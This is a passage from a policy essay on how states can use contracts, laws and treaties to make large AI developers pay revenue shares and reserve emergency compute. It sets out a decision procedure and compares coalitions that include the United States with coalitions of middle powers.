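A contract is harder for a new government to undo than a duty on the state, because the company still owes what it promised after its home state changes policy. The government can block deliveries of compute or models, but it would usually need a specific law or order to stop a company paying a debt abroad. Contracts therefore protect payments from political change better than they protect deliveries of emergency compute.

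This protection weakens democratic control. Voters who elect a new parliament because they dislike the deal may be unable to change it until the contracts expire. An agency could also settle important terms privately with a company, whereas parliaments debate and amend laws in public. States could reduce these problems by having their parliaments approve the standard contract and by publishing every signed contract. Recipients should have a say too, because companies and rich states would otherwise decide what poor countries need.

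### Why not simply legislate?

Only a state can order Nvidia or a cloud provider to refuse a customer, and a state that can order Google's suppliers to refuse Google could instead order Google to pay.

A law has large advantages if the company is within the state's reach. It does not require the company's consent, so the participation condition no longer applies. The company in the earlier example that refused to sign because it had found another supplier would still owe the money. Tax officials can demand records and seize assets without first spending two years in arbitration. A law also works against a developer that already owns enough chips to last through a cut-off.

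This argument is close to decisive for a developer's home state, but much weaker for a state that controls something the developer needs and has little power over the developer itself. South Korea could stop sales of memory chips to an American developer's suppliers, but it would struggle to tax that developer's worldwide revenue. With contracts, such a state can allow supply only if the developer signs, which creates a debt that the agency can enforce in other countries.

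Under a contract, the company also owes the money directly to the agency. If the United States collected it as a tax instead, the American government would control the proceeds, and other countries would depend on Congress to pass them on each year.

Contracts can also be more specific. A treaty might require states to promote access to computing capacity in emergencies, while the sample contract requires one company to release 10% of its chips within 72 hours. A statute could impose the same requirement, but every member's parliament would have to pass matching technical rules and keep updating them.

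### A treaty that makes companies sign

The two approaches can work together. States would accept a duty to supply large developers only if they have signed the standard contract, and the contract would set out what the developers owe. The central clause of the treaty might read:

> Each member shall forbid anyone in its territory to supply a Developer with more than $10 million of AI chips or computing capacity a year unless the Developer has signed the standard contract.

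The system would work like this:

1. The treaty creates the agency and fixes the main terms of the contract. Each member passes a law that requires chip sellers and cloud providers to have a licence to serve large developers.
2. A developer signs the contract, and the agency adds it to a public list.
3. Suppliers check the list before they accept an order or renew a rental.
4. If a tribunal confirms a serious breach, the agency removes the developer from the list and suppliers must stop serving it.

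Members that rely on their markets could put the same condition on sales of AI services. If a developer designs its own chips, as Google does, the regime would need a separate rule for the foundry that makes those chips.

Parts of this design appear in the proposals that bind states. Trager and colleagues would license AI companies and forbid operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips to serve unlicensed companies. Belfield would let governments make a company's access to large numbers of chips depend on its compliance with safety rules. A benefit-sharing regime would only have to change the condition, from being licensed or compliant to having signed the contract.

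The provisions on cloud access need the most work. A regime can withdraw rented compute faster than anything else, but Koopmanschap and Barten found that only one of the eight detailed proposals for AI agreements they compared, by Scher and colleagues, would restrict cloud access for non-members. Two would require cloud providers to check their customers.

The treaty should also borrow the rule that makes enforcement a condition of membership. If the Netherlands let its cloud providers serve a company that had not signed the contract, other members would stop sending it advanced chips. Trager et al. and Scholefield et al. both cite research that treaties work better when they include enforcement tied to trade or finance. But members would hesitate to punish a state that makes something they all need. To limit the damage if such a state leaves, the contracts should stay in force and let the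 agency keep any deposits it holds.

### A decision procedure

A group of states can choose among these instruments in four steps:

1. If the developer's home state is a member and will pass a law, put the main duties in that law.
2. If it is not, check whether members control something the developer cannot easily replace. If they do, agree by treaty to withhold it from companies that have not signed.
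3. If members control only their own markets, and these are too small to justify a large demand, charge local sales by law and offer the contract as an alternative.
4. Whichever instrument the group chooses, put any duty that should outlast the present governments in a contract and collect part of the money in advance.

### A coalition that includes the United States

The first step settles most of this case, because Congress could require large developers to pay 1% of AI revenue above the threshold and to reserve compute for emergencies. Export licences would not be enough, because they do not cover chips used inside the United States.

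The law should still make developers sign the agency's contract. Suppose five developers each owe $600 million a year and a later Congress repeals the law. If the duty to pay existed only in the law, payments would stop. If the developers had also signed the sample contract, they would have to give 18 months' notice before leaving it, so the agency would receive another $4.5 billion. Congress could try to cancel the contracts too, but that would be a more drastic step than repealing a law.

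The United States could join through an ordinary law passed by both houses, as it did with the World Trade Organization, instead of a treaty that needs two-thirds of the Senate. The president would still have to agree, or Congress would have to override a veto. The president's advisers also matter more than the export agency, BIS, in licensing foreign buyers. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule.

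Under that rule, the United States could also bind Chinese developers, which it cannot tax, by making the contract a condition of its licences. Other members would need to impose the same condition, or Chinese companies could rent from data centres whose chips the American rule did not cover.

### A coalition of middle powers

Countries such as Brazil, India and Japan cannot legislate for what American or Chinese developers do in their home countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together they can keep some control over the technology they use. Certification would suit them badly because it would close their markets to every American and Chinese company. The chip-making states could withhold more, but they are unlikely to confront Washington. Most middle-power coalitions would therefore end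 up at the third step.

They could begin with a 5% charge on local AI sales. The developer in the earlier example has $60 billion in worldwide revenue, including $1.2 billion from each mid-sized country. If twelve of these countries imposed the charge, the developer would owe $720 million a year. It would probably pay, because the charge would take only a tenth of its profit in each country.

The countries could then offer to drop the charge for any developer that signs the contract. A payment of 1% of worldwide revenue would cost this developer $600 million a year, so it should also be willing to accept other duties costing up to $120 million, such as a reserve of emergency compute. A developer that refused would still pay the local charges, and nobody would lose access to its models. But finance ministries would have to give up the revenue from those charges, so the countries should commit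 to the exemption in a treaty before they offer the contract.

Trade agreements may be the quickest way to make that commitment. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that regional groups can move faster than global ones because they have fewer members with more similar views. Its Chinese version, Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), reports that ASEAN, the Southeast Asian group, is adding AI provisions to its digital economy agreement. A member that breaks a binding trade agreement can lose trade benefits, which is a stronger threat than anything in a summit declaration.

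American pressure could split the coalition. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft American letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's AI framework. The United States might treat a benefit-sharing treaty the same way, especially if China helped to run it. The coalition should keep its agency separate from China's framework and charge Chinese and American developers the same rate. It should also start with more countries than it needs. In the example, the charges in ten countries would equal the cost of the contract payment, so if three of the twelve countries left, the developer would pay less by refusing the contract and paying the local charges in the other nine.
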